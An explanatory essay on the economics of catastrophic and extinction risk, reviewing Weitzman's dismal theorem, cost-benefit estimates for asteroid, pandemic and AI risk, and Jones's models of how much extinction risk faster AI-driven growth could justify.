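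Nordhaus objected to averaging the studies' 5% levels. If the studies are based on independent evidence, he argued, combining them should give a narrower curve than most of them give separately, and averaging loses that precision. Weitzman answered that climate scientists mostly see the studies as rival models, which can't be combined like repeated measurements. He added that even a 2% chance of more than 6.4°C would disturb him. His reply is fair on this point, but the 20°C figure rests on very little, as he admitted.

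### Does the theorem recommend anything?

Nordhaus's most useful objection is that the dismal theorem describes how bad the future might be without including any policies, while a cost-benefit analysis compares futures with and without some action. If an asteroid is too large for anyone to deflect, its expected harm may be enormous and still have no bearing on what to do. A cost-benefit analysis should therefore count only the part of the tail that a policy can remove.

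Climate policy seems able to remove a large part of the bad tail. If the probability of extreme warming follows a power law, holding greenhouse gases at 500 ppm rather than 700 lowers the chance of at least 10°C of warming from 3.2% to 0.8%. By the end of his 2009 paper, Weitzman was asking how much a policy would cost and how much of the bad tail it would remove. He applied the same test to nuclear power, storing carbon dioxide under the sea floor, and geoengineering (deliberate interventions such as putting reflective particles in the stratosphere), which have bad tails of their own.

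### Thin tails can justify strict policy too

Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, argued in the same 2011 symposium as Weitzman and Nordhaus that people can favour strict climate policy without believing in a fat tail. If there is a limit to how much an extra unit of consumption can be worth, the infinities vanish, and a thin-tailed distribution can justify as much spending as a fat-tailed one, or more, as Weitzman's own numbers show.

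| Greenhouse gases | 5°C or more, power law | 5°C or more, normal curve | 10°C or more, power law | 10°C or more, normal curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 ppm | 6.5% | 2.0% | 0.83% | almost 0 |
| 600 ppm | 15% | 14% | 1.9% | 0.001% |
| 700 ppm | 25% | 29% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 800 ppm | 38% | 42% | 4.8% | 0.64% |

At 700 and 800 ppm, the normal curve gives a higher chance of at least 5°C of warming than the fat-tailed curve, which has more probability on extreme warming and less on moderately bad outcomes. The case for cutting emissions is therefore stronger under the normal curve if 5°C is already ruinous and 10°C is not much worse, but stronger under the fat-tailed curve if true disaster begins nearer 10°C. Either way, a 25% or 29% chance of at least 5°C is high enough to matter without an argument about tails.

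Weitzman claimed only that thin-tailed models failed a stress test, not that they were wrong. He compared the problem to house insurance. One adviser says you don't need it because so few houses like yours burn down, and another says you need full cover. If they seem equally credible, you would favor the second, because wrongly trusting the first has much worse consequences. The argument works when insurance is affordable, but it gets weaker as the premium approaches the 83% of consumption in his own example.

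### Waiting to learn

Even a frightening risk of disaster might not justify much spending now if people could watch for warning signs and change course. Weitzman agreed that this would be sensible for pollutants that clear quickly, such as sulphur dioxide, but carbon dioxide stays in the air far longer. He cites a 2009 study in which Susan Solomon and colleagues calculated that if all emissions stopped, about 70% of the excess carbon dioxide over the pre-industrial level would remain after a century, and about 40% after a thousand years. If the concentration peaked at 800 ppm, it would still be about 650 ppm after 100 years of zero emissions. The oceans also take centuries to warm fully, so the worst effects arrive long after the emissions that cause them.

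Weitzman also gave an argument for waiting. Money spent on clean energy is hard to recover if the danger turns out to be small, so action and delay both involve commitments that are hard to reverse. The value of waiting to learn more therefore depends on whether warnings arrive while there is still time to respond. Weitzman wanted serious research on geoengineering because it might quickly reduce the chance of catastrophe in an emergency, though he did not think it should be the first line of defence.

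### Other disasters, including runaway computers

One objection to the theorem is that it might apply to many hazards, and would then imply that we should spend everything on each of them. In 2009 Weitzman listed the candidates he took seriously: biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, strangelets (hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter), pandemics, runaway computer systems and nuclear proliferation. He thought each might deserve its own analysis, but he did not feel that any was nearly as critical as climate change, and he allowed that this might be little more than raw intuition.

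He gave reasons for only two. Genetically modified crops worried him less because natural selection has already tried countless combinations of genes, so an artificial one is unlikely to overrun the wild. In his terms, this is strong prior knowledge, or a high k. For asteroids, there is plenty of data on orbits and past collisions, or a high n. He estimated that a climate cataclysm within two centuries was about 10,000 times as likely as an asteroid impact of the size that occurs once in 100 million years. His own figures, 1% and 2 in a million, give 5,000, which does not change his point.

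Weitzman listed runaway computers in 2009, and again as "runaway rogue computers" in his 2011 article, without analyzing them. By the reasoning of his two tests, they belong closer to climate change than to asteroids, because there was no record of past cases to supply a high n and no process like natural selection had already tried the possibilities. This does not show that the risk is large, since the theorem assumes that the worst outcome is possible and does not explain how the danger would arise. Nordhaus concluded in his draft that there was no "loaded gun" of strong tail dominance in climate change, but he named asteroids and "robotic enslavement" among the exotic events that still justify careful attention to tails.

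### Catastrophe in the price of carbon

Climate economists give much of their advice as a single number, the social cost of carbon, which is the money value of the harm from one more ton of carbon dioxide. Weitzman wanted any model behind such a number that simulates thousands of possible futures to include those that destroy 99% of consumption or more before its builder cuts off anything worse. He also wanted it to sample the worst futures far more often than they would come up by chance. Otherwise, he wrote, it might violate best practice, because a run of ordinary simulations will usually miss the few cases that account for most of the expected harm.

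In 2023 EPA raised its central estimate of the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 to $190, using a 2% discount rate. The figure is an average over thousands of simulated futures, including some with high climate sensitivity. But the agency said it had left out many known effects of climate change and had probably understated the total harm. In January 2025 the White House disbanded the interagency group that had set the values for federal use.

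## What is it worth to lower the chance of human extinction?

The value of a statistical life was developed for small risks to individuals, such as those from a dangerous job or a polluted street. Researchers first extended it to human extinction by multiplying the number of people who would die by the value of each life and the probability of extinction, then comparing the result with what governments were spending. Later researchers have disagreed about which lives to count and whether adding up individual deaths is an adequate way to value the loss of everyone.

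### Posner's asteroids and colliders

Richard Posner, an American judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, tried to answer this question in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He studied asteroids, abrupt climate change, bioterrorism and the remote chance that a particle accelerator would produce strangelets. He set aside superintelligent machines because he thought they needed decades more science before they could threaten anyone. Parson's *The Big One* (2007), a long and often exasperated review of the book, goes through his numbers.

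For an asteroid 10 km wide, Posner counted 6 billion deaths, doubled them to allow for future lives that would never begin, and valued each at $50,000, for a loss of $600 trillion. He then worked backwards from spending to the probability that would justify it, a method he called inverse cost-benefit analysis. The world was spending about $4 million a year on the asteroid threat, which equals the expected loss if the yearly chance of impact is about 1 in 150 million. That is close to astronomers' estimates, so the budget looked about right. For an asteroid 2 km wide, he counted 1.5 billion deaths at $2 million each, a loss of $3 quadrillion. The same budget would equal the expected loss only if the yearly chance were 1 in 750 million, but the real chance was about 1 in 250,000.

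The two values of life differ because Posner cut the usual figure a hundredfold for risks below 1 in a million. On his numbers, human extinction therefore costs a fifth as much as the death of a quarter of humanity. People already pay less to avoid a smaller risk, in proportion to its size, and Parson is not persuaded by any of Posner's reasons for also lowering the price per unit of risk. Without the cut, Posner's case for spending more on the largest asteroids gets stronger.

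Parson's more serious criticism is that the backwards method ignores how far a policy can lower the risk, a fault Nordhaus also finds in the dismal theorem. If 1% more spending always lowers the probability by e%, the best amount to spend is e times the expected loss, or a tenth of it when e is 0.1.

Posner's case against the collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York depends even more on a guess about the chance of disaster. He put the collider's net value at $400 million before counting the danger. With a 1 in 10 million chance each year of losing $600 trillion, the expected cost over ten years, at a 3% discount rate, is about $500 million, which exceeds that value. A team at the European laboratory CERN had put the upper limit for the yearly chance at 1 in 500 million, which reduces the expected cost to $10 million. The lowest upper limit from Brookhaven's own team reduces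 it to $10,000.

### Counting people who are not yet born

Posner allowed for future generations by doubling the death toll. Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, based his estimate on their years of life. He assumed humanity might otherwise last another 1.6 million years, with 10 billion people alive at any time, which makes 16 quadrillion years of life. If a $20 billion system for finding and deflecting asteroids halved a one-in-a-million risk of extinction this century, it would save 8 billion years of life on average, at $2.50 each. American health programmes commonly spend tens of thousands of dollars to save a year of life.

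In a passage that RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) quotes, Matheny also wrote that ordinary values of life would justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year on asteroid defence even if humanity were going to die out within a generation. That is plausible, since Parson gives an expected toll from all asteroids of 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year, which comes to between $2 billion and $50 billion a year at $2 million to $5 million per death.

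*How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (Newberry 2021) redoes the analysis for the searches that astronomers have carried out, which cost about $600 million. Before the searches, the chance that an asteroid 1 to 10 km wide would hit the Earth within a century was about 1 in 5,000. Newberry assumes that such an impact would kill 1.9 billion people and that early warning gives a 1-in-20 chance of preventing it. Counting only the immediate victims, the searches then cost about $31,600 per life saved. If humanity's future holds 10^14 lives on Earth, and an asteroid of 10 km or more has a 1% chance of ending it, the cost is $18,000 per life. If people settle the solar system and so have more descendants, but the other assumptions stay the same, one dollar saves about 500 million lives.

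Numbers like these can justify almost any expense. RealClearScience reports a calculation by the writer Bryan Walsh that values every present and future life at $50,000, which puts the cost of extinction at $150 quintillion. Walsh concludes that it would make economic sense to spend up to $750 trillion a year, more than nine times the world economy, to prevent a cataclysmic asteroid strike. His calculation implies that the yearly chance of a strike is 1 in 200,000, which fits asteroids one or two kilometres wide. For a 10 km asteroid, with a yearly chance of 1 in 100 million, the same calculation gives $1.5 trillion a year, still far more than any government would pay.

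### A case that counts only the living

The researcher Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the US government should spend far more on preventing disasters, even if future generations do not matter at all. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and consider the risks from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI.

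They take their probabilities mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord. In 2020 he put the risk over the next hundred years at 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics, and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5%. If these are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or 83%, which leaves a 17% risk. Spread evenly, that is 1.85% a decade. If a catastrophe kills 5 billion of the world's 9 billion people, each American has at least a 5/9 chance of dying in it. An American's risk of dying this way within ten years is therefore about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

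All of these estimates are judgments, because there are no past cases to count. The AI figure is a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 multiplied by a 20% chance that it would then end in existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The median answer in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers was 5%. Shulman and Thornley admit that such answers have shifted with small changes in the question's wording.

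Their package includes vaccine prototypes, better protective equipment, safer laboratories, a network that looks for new pathogens in wastewater, nuclear diplomacy, and research on AI safety and governance. It would cost about $320 billion over ten years, which they round up to $400 billion. They claim that it would cut the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, and that 0.5 points is a better estimate.

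| | Cautious assumptions | Central assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the chance of catastrophe | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Expected American lives saved | 181,500 | about 917,000 |
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Discount rate | 7% | 3% |
| Present value of the benefit | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| Benefit per dollar of cost | $1.60 | $20 |

The calculation leaves out everyone outside the United States, and it puts all the costs at the start of the decade and all the benefits at the end. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so their share alone is worth $517 billion in the cautious case.

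The weak point is the estimate of how much the package would reduce the risk, which rests on intuition. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a thousand worlds that fit the present evidence, and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. But the package would break even with a smaller reduction, of one world in 1,600 at the cautious prices or one in 4,000 at the central prices. Costs are also very uncertain. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* estimates that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.01% would cost between $1.1 billion and $3.5 trillion a year. Shulman and Thornley's package is near the low end of that range, since it would cost $40 billion a year and is supposed to achieve at least ten times that reduction in the risk of a broader class of disasters.

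The case for the package looks stronger when its parts are considered separately. The pandemic measures cost about $30 billion a year, more than nine-tenths of the total. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, even ignoring the risk of extinction. The AI measures cost at most $10 billion over the decade. At the cautious prices, they pay for themselves if they lower the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 65,000. A critic would have to argue that the danger from AI is negligible or that the money would have almost no effect on it.

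### Why a democracy cannot use the bigger number

Shulman and Thornley are responding to longtermists, people who are especially concerned that humanity's distant future goes well. According to one prominent longtermist argument, extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent an enormous number of people from living good lives. If so, even a minute cut in the risk justifies almost any sacrifice today. A government that believed this would pay scientists to leave risky fields, and would build sealed colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation. It would fund these measures by raising taxes and cutting pensions, medical care, parks and sport. Shulman and Thornley think that most citizens would soon vote it out.

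They also claim that little would be lost by giving this up, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies the measures that lower existential risk most, and further measures partly duplicate them. Suppose a dangerous pathogen has a 10% chance of escaping and then a 10% chance of ending civilisation, a total risk of 1%. Safer research that halves the first chance would remove half a percentage point on its own, as would early detection that halves the second. If both are adopted, whichever comes later removes only a quarter of a point.

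Shulman and Thornley would count what living people are willing to pay, out of moral concern, for projects that mainly benefit the unborn, such as refuges where a few survivors could rebuild. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, the total would be $1.65 billion a year.

The objection from democracy is about what a government can keep doing with its citizens' consent. Voters' reluctance is not evidence about how much the unborn count. The claim that ordinary analysis gets "almost" as far is a judgment, which the two authors support with a graph that they say is not to scale. The claim is most convincing while spending is low and cheap measures remain unfunded.

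### Several catastrophes at once

Testing each project on its own seems the natural way to choose among them. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, prove that it can give the wrong answer. Even if the benefit of averting each catastrophe exceeds its cost, society should not necessarily avert them all. In their model a catastrophe destroys a share of consumption, and averting it costs a permanent share of consumption, τ (tau). Let w be the share that society would give up to avert that catastrophe if it were the only one on offer. For γ above 1, each project has a benefit term and a cost term:

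B = (1 − w)^(1−γ) − 1

K = (1 − τ)^(1−γ) − 1

The rule is to choose the set of projects with the highest score, where

score = (1 + the sum of the Bs) / (the product of the (1 + K)s)

Doing nothing scores 1. The interaction arises because benefits add up while costs multiply. In an example with made-up numbers, γ is 2. Society would give up 40% of consumption to avert a deadly virus, and averting it would cost 10%. Society would give up 20% to avert nuclear terrorism, and averting that would cost 15%.

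| Projects | 1 + sum of Bs | Product of (1 + K)s | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Virus only | 1.67 | 1.11 | 1.50 |
| Nuclear terrorism only | 1.25 | 1.18 | 1.06 |
| Both | 1.92 | 1.31 | 1.47 |

Each project beats doing nothing, but the best choice is to avert the virus and live with the risk of nuclear terrorism. Averting the virus removes many of the poorest futures, in which a nuclear attack would have hurt most. Society's willingness to pay to avert nuclear terrorism then falls from 20% of consumption to 13%, which is less than the project costs. When γ is above 1, a project that isn't worth its cost alone isn't worth it in any combination either.

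Martin and Pindyck applied the rule to seven catastrophes, including a mega-virus, climate change, bioterrorism and earthquakes. According to Mapping Ignorance's *Which catastrophes should be averted?*, the set worth averting depends in a complicated way on γ and on society's patience. Governments usually still assess such projects one at a time, according to a research summary from the American Economic Association. This does little harm for small projects, because projects with smaller benefits interact less. The $40 billion a year in Shulman and Thornley's package is a fraction of 1% of American consumption. The rule would matter for proposals that take tens of percent of consumption, such as Weitzman's 83%.

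The 2015 model values lost consumption, but deaths reduce welfare much more. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* explains that a fall in consumption takes a little utility from everyone, while a death takes all of one person's. With Jones's numbers for γ = 2, where utility today is 6, a 5% fall in everyone's consumption lowers average utility by 0.05. The death of 5% of people lowers it by 0.3, about six times as much. Martin and Pindyck's *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2019) combines the two kinds of loss and finds that avoiding major pandemics is worth 10% or more of annual consumption.

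### Ten percent of people, or a 10% chance of losing everyone

All these calculations treat a catastrophe as many separate deaths. For example, 8 billion people might face one of two dangers. The first is certain to kill 10% of them, chosen at random. The second has a 10% chance of killing everyone and a 90% chance of killing nobody. In both cases, each person has a 10% chance of dying and the expected toll is 800 million. Cost-benefit analysis adds up what people would pay to lower their own risk, so it puts the same price on preventing either danger.

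The certain loss is worse in some ways. It leaves billions of people in mourning and divides humanity into the lucky and the unlucky, while the shared danger treats everyone alike and will probably kill no one. But anyone who counts future lives will judge the shared danger worse, because humanity can recover from the certain loss but not from extinction. With Newberry's figure of 10^14 future lives, the shared danger destroys 10^13 of them on average, more than 12,000 times the 800 million.

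The economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson give an evolutionary reason to expect people to fear shared risks more than independent ones. Suppose that in every generation each individual has a 10% chance of dying young, and each survivor leaves 1.2 offspring. If the deaths are independent, the population grows by 8% a generation and is 47 times as large after 50 generations. If everyone lives or dies together, the average size by then is also 47 times the original, but that average combines a 0.5% chance of a population 9,100 times as large with a 99.5% chance that nobody is left. A lineage that treats the two risks as equal will eventually take the shared one and die out, so the survivors should mostly descend from those who avoided it.

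Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that a hypothetical planner who maximises everyone's welfare would pay a great deal to lower the risk of extinction from AI. In a separate paper, they discuss the argument that evolution made people averse to shared risk. If people are averse to it, a value of a statistical life (VSL) estimated from risky jobs would understate what they would pay to avoid extinction, because workers' accidents are almost entirely independent of one another.

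The argument explains why people might have such a preference, but it doesn't show that they do or that they should. Our ancestors' shared risks were droughts and raids that wiped out one band while others survived, so nothing in that history tested attitudes to the extinction of the species. People's answers also depend on how the question is asked. In a 2019 survey by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, which Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the question prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they were asked to suppose that future lives would be much better than today's.

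### Is extinction bad in itself?

Some philosophers would deny that extinction involves any loss beyond the deaths. On a strict person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist lose nothing. If everyone freely chose not to have children, humanity would end, but on this view nobody would have been wronged. In 1984 the British philosopher Derek Parfit contrasted this view with the total view, which counts all the wellbeing there will ever be.

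The Australian politician and economist Andrew Leigh discusses the choice in *The economics of human extinction* (2026), an Australian Treasury lecture. In his formula, as in the hazard-rate calculation, a year's welfare counts only if humanity survives to enjoy it, so extinction removes every later year from the sum. On a person-affecting view, the years that matter end within about a century even without extinction, because people now alive die of other causes.

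Leigh finds it hard to believe that additional good lives have no value, and he objects to discounting future lives like money. At 5% a year, one life in the time of Columbus counts for about 39 billion lives today, more than the world's population. But lower discount rates lead back to the enormous sums that Shulman and Thornley wanted to avoid. Leigh also reports an argument that the total welfare of animals may already be negative. Human survival would then matter to animals mainly because people might one day reduce their suffering.

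The person-affecting view reduces the value of preventing extinction by less than it seems to. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* counts only the 7.6 billion people alive when it appeared, with a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. Immediate extinction would cost them 247 billion years of life, so removing a 1% chance of it saves about 2.5 billion years on average. Most of the benefits Shulman and Thornley estimate also go to people already living. The choice of view matters most for refuges, and for deciding how much more to spend once the cheap measures are funded.

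### Does the price of a small risk hold for a large one?

The VSL is suitable only for small changes in risk, up to about 1 in 1,000 according to Parson. With Jones's numbers, we can calculate how inaccurate it is for larger changes. To remove a risk of death p, someone with a utility of 6 today would give up consumption until 7 − 1/c equals 6 × (1 − p). The table compares that sacrifice with p multiplied by the VSL, both as a share of the person's consumption for the rest of their life.

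| Risk removed | Multiplying by the VSL | What the person would give up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 6% | 5.7% |
| 10% | 60% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 300% | 75% |

The package that Shulman and Thornley propose stays within the safe range, because even by their central estimate it would cut each American's risk of death by only about 1 in 3,600 a year.

Multiplying by the VSL overstates what people could pay to remove a 10% risk of extinction, but understates what they would have to gain before they accepted one. A Harvard Crimson review of Posner's book repeats his example of Russian roulette, with its one-in-six chance of death. He thought most people would want a great deal of money to play, perhaps billions of dollars. On Jones's numbers no sum would be enough, because even at the ceiling of 7, a five-in-six chance of living is worth 5.8, less than the 6 the person already has.

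## How much extinction risk would faster growth from AI be worth?

Advanced AI might bring faster growth and perhaps longer lives, but at some risk of human extinction. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks how large that risk could be before the gains stopped being worth it. He does not claim to know whether anyone should shut AI down. His models are simple enough to work through by hand, and they show which assumptions the answer depends on.

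### When to switch the AI off

Jones models an AI that society can switch on and off. While it runs, consumption per person grows by g = 10% a year, five times the average American rate of the past 150 years, and each year carries a chance δ that the AI kills everyone. Switching it off ends both the growth and the danger. Society chooses only how many years, T, to run it. To simplify the algebra, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, so running the AI for T years multiplies consumption by e^(gT) and leaves a chance of survival of e^(−δT).

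One more year of running raises consumption by 10%, but it also costs each person a chance δ of losing the rest of their life. To compare the two, Jones needs a price for a year of life, and he takes it from the VSL. A 40-year-old with a VSL of $10 million and 40 years left to live values each year at $250,000, which is about six times the average American's yearly consumption of $40,000. In the model, the price is

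v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

where u′(c) is the utility of one extra unit of consumption. Dividing by u′(c) converts utility into consumption, and dividing by c expresses the result in years of consumption, so v is about 6 today. Another year of running pays as long as δ × v(c) is less than g. The planner should therefore switch the AI off at the level of consumption c* where

v(c*) = g/δ

When γ is 1 or more, v rises as people get richer, because they have better lives to lose and gain less from extra money. The case for continuing to run the AI therefore weakens as it makes people richer.

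With δ at 1%, g/δ is 10, so the AI should run until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption instead of six.

- At γ = 1, v(c) = 6 + log c. This reaches 10 when log c is 4, which means that consumption has grown 55-fold. At 10% a year that takes 40 years, and the total risk is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.
- At γ = 2, v(c) = 7c − 1. This reaches 10 when c is 11/7, or 1.57. That takes 4.5 years, and the total risk is 4%.

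A 55-fold rise in consumption is about as large as the gap between the least developed countries and the United States today. American income per person has risen only about 18-fold since 1870. For a planner with γ at 1, the 40-year run raises expected utility from 6 to 6.7, which is a 0.67 chance of survival multiplied by a utility of 10. For a planner with γ at 2, it lowers expected utility to 4.7, because 55 times the consumption raises utility only to 6.98, and there is still a one-in-three chance that everyone dies.

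If δ is 2%, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the AI should never run, even at γ = 1. Jones made up both values of δ, so other values are worth trying.

| Yearly risk δ | γ = 1: rise in consumption, length of run, total risk | γ = 2: rise in consumption, length of run, total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.2 million-fold, 140 years, 50% | 3-fold, 11 years, 5.3% |
| 1% | 55-fold, 40 years, 33% | 1.57-fold, 4.5 years, 4.4% |
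| 1.5% | 1.9-fold, 6.7 years, 9.5% | 1.1-fold, 11 months, 1.4% |
| 2% | not used | not used |

At γ = 1, a safer AI leads to a higher total risk, because the planner responds to the lower yearly risk, δ, by running the AI for much longer. This is a strange feature of log utility and does not depend on Jones's made-up 1% yearly risk. As δ approaches zero, the total risk the planner accepts approaches 63%. At γ = 2, the total never exceeds 5.4%, whatever δ is.

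### A single gamble

Jones's other model drops the off switch. Society either adopts the AI for good or never does, and the whole danger comes at the moment of adoption. If people survive, consumption grows at 10% a year forever. Without AI it grows at 2%. The cutoff is the risk at which the two choices are equally good:

cutoff = 1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with AI)

When γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c. With Jones's parameters, the weight on future welfare falls by 2% a year, one point from impatience (net of births) and one from mortality. A utility of 1 in every future year is therefore worth 1/0.02, or 50.

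- If everyone lived at the ceiling of 7 forever, welfare would be 7 × 50 = 350.
- Without AI, people fall short of the ceiling by 1/c. The shortfall is 1 today and shrinks by 2% a year as they get richer, so its total value is 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25. Welfare is 350 − 25 = 325.
- With AI and 10% growth, the shortfall shrinks faster and is worth 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3. Welfare is 341.7.
- The cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

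The most extreme case is a singularity, which here means that consumption becomes infinite on the first day. Welfare then equals the full 350, and the cutoff is 25/350, or 7.1%. Today's utility of 6 is one-seventh below the ceiling, so a planner who expected no growth without AI would accept a one-in-seven risk of extinction to reach the ceiling immediately. The cutoff is half that because ordinary growth of 2% would eventually close the gap too and, after discounting, provides half the benefit without the risk.

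Infinite wealth raises the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%. *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), quotes Jones as saying that 10% growth "would be just as good as a singularity". On these numbers, 10% growth gives two-thirds of the gain from a singularity.

The table below gives the cutoffs for other values of γ, with and without a halving of mortality. The row for γ = 1.5 uses Jones's formula and settings but is not in his paper.

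| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Singularity | Singularity, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 1.5 | 10.3% | 33.7% | 16.7% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for a singularity. Jones finds this result unappealing.

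Jones later called the choice the Oppenheimer question, after the physicist who led the building of the first atomic bomb. His lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), give a cutoff of 33% for log utility and "2% or less" for γ of 2 or 3. The 2023 paper's cutoff for γ = 2 was 4.9%, so the "2% or less" figure fits γ = 3 better. The median researcher in the 2022 survey of machine learning experts put the danger at 5%, almost exactly the 2023 cutoff for γ = 2, so small changes to the model can reverse its conclusion.

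### Longer lives

The ceiling limits the value of extra consumption, but not of extra years of life. An AI that could bring 10% growth would probably also find treatments for cancer and heart disease. Jones supposes that it halves mortality, from 1% a year to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200. The weight on later welfare then falls by only 1.5% a year. At γ = 2, life at the ceiling is worth 7/0.015 = 467, and the shortfall below the ceiling reduces this by 1/(0.015 + 0.10) = 8.7. Welfare with AI is therefore 458 instead of 342, which raises the cutoff from 4.9% to 29%.

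Nearly all of this comes from the extra years of life. If the AI halved mortality but left growth at 2%, the cutoff would still be about 26%. Jones explains that mortality and extinction are "in the same units". A person who faces a yearly chance of dying from cancer and a chance of dying from AI cares only about the total risk.

A lower discount rate can raise or lower the cutoff. Jones reduces the yearly fall in the weight on later years by 1.45 percentage points. If AI doesn't reduce mortality, this lowers the singularity cutoff at γ = 2 from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. In that case, if the weight didn't fall at all, the cutoff would be zero. But if AI also halves mortality, the cutoff rises from 30% to 91%. The weight then falls by only 0.05% a year with AI, compared with 0.55% without it, so the future with AI is worth about eleven times as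 much.

Part of that jump comes from population growth, since Jones holds the birth rate fixed while fewer people die. He uses a simpler case to show that this growth doesn't explain all of it. Suppose the same number of people are born every year, each lives a fixed number of years, and nobody discounts the future. Doubling the length of life then doubles the number of people alive at any time, and a planner who adds up everyone's welfare would accept a 50% risk of extinction to achieve it, which is far below 91% but still very high.

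The mortality result is the paper's best argument for taking large risks, but it depends on assumptions that are open to doubt. One is that medicine would otherwise never improve. If other research would halve mortality after 50 years anyway, the 29% cutoff falls to about 20%. Another is that the cures must come from the dangerous system. Jones's examples of medical progress from AI are protein folding and drug discovery, where people were already using AI in 2023. If narrower tools can deliver most of the cures, the cures are little reason to accept the risk from a more powerful AI.

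The third is the assumption, also made in ordinary cost-benefit analysis, that a danger to everyone at once is no worse than separate dangers to each person. Jones acknowledges that many people feel otherwise and that their view would lead to more cautious cutoffs. The assumption matters more here than anywhere else in the paper, because the trade is entirely between one kind of death and another.

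The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) counts only people alive now and assumes they would live 40 more years on average without superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. If superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live another 1,400 years on average. Launching it would then raise average life expectancy if (1 − extinction risk) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the cutoff would be 33%.

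Ignoring future generations lowered the value of preventing extinction only modestly in the previous section, but here it removes the main reason for caution, since people who are going to die anyway have only decades to lose. The 97% cutoff is also sensitive to the discount rate. At 3%, Bostrom's medium case, the remaining life is worth 1/(0.025 + 0.03), or 18 years, without superintelligence and about 33 years with it, which lowers the cutoff to 44%.

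### More people

If longer lives justify more risk because they increase the population, a higher birth rate should too. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a post on the blog Splitting Infinity, harsimony (2024) calls it silly to assume that AI could double lifespans and bring infinite growth but leave births unchanged. The post replaces Jones's mortality rate with the growth rate of the whole population. If AI raises that rate from 1% to 2% a year, the acceptable risk is 52%, compared with 30% in Jones's original model when AI halves mortality.

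The acceptable risk rises in a straight line as population growth gets faster, and it eventually passes 100%, which makes no sense. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (2024), the economist Tom Houlden found something similar in the switch-off model when he supposed that the population also grows at a rate n while the AI runs. The rule then becomes v(c*) = g/(δ − n), so population growth of 1% a year offsets half of a 2% extinction risk. If n is higher than δ, running the AI for another year always looks worthwhile, and following the rule forever almost certainly leads to extinction.

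To avoid this, harsimony values each additional person less as the population grows, just as extra consumption is worth less to the rich. The acceptable risk is 36% when the logarithm of the population replaces its size, and 8% with stronger aversion to risk over population size.

The 36% figure is unreliable because its derivation sets today's population to 1 to simplify the mathematics, on the grounds that adding a constant to a utility function changes nothing. But the logarithm of 1 is zero, which is also the utility of extinction, so the formula gives no value to the people alive today, only to later population growth. With a population of 8 billion, γ of 2 and a discount rate of 3%, the acceptable risk for a singularity is about 10%. The 8% figure already uses today's population. Once existing people count, diminishing value brings the acceptable risk back close to Jones's 7.1%.

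The post also raises the question of repeated gambles. Jones's cutoffs are for a single decision, but AI developers may face a new decision with each generation of systems. Accepting a 4.9% risk five times gives a 22% chance of extinction. A planner who recalculated each time would become more cautious, because survivors would be richer. At twice today's consumption, the cutoff for 10% growth at γ = 2 is only 2.4%.

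### Who is taking the gamble?

The same arithmetic applies to people who differ in wealth today. The cutoff is 10% for someone who consumes half as much as the average American, and 2.4% for someone who consumes twice as much. SIEPR reports Jones's view that poorer countries may therefore tolerate more risk from AI than rich ones. These figures assume that everyone has the same utility function. The formula fails for the poorest countries, where it wrongly implies that life is worse than death.

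Jones also says that if AI entrepreneurs are unusually tolerant of risk, they may take gambles that the average person would refuse. His calculation instead leaves the decision to a hypothetical planner who weighs everyone's welfare.

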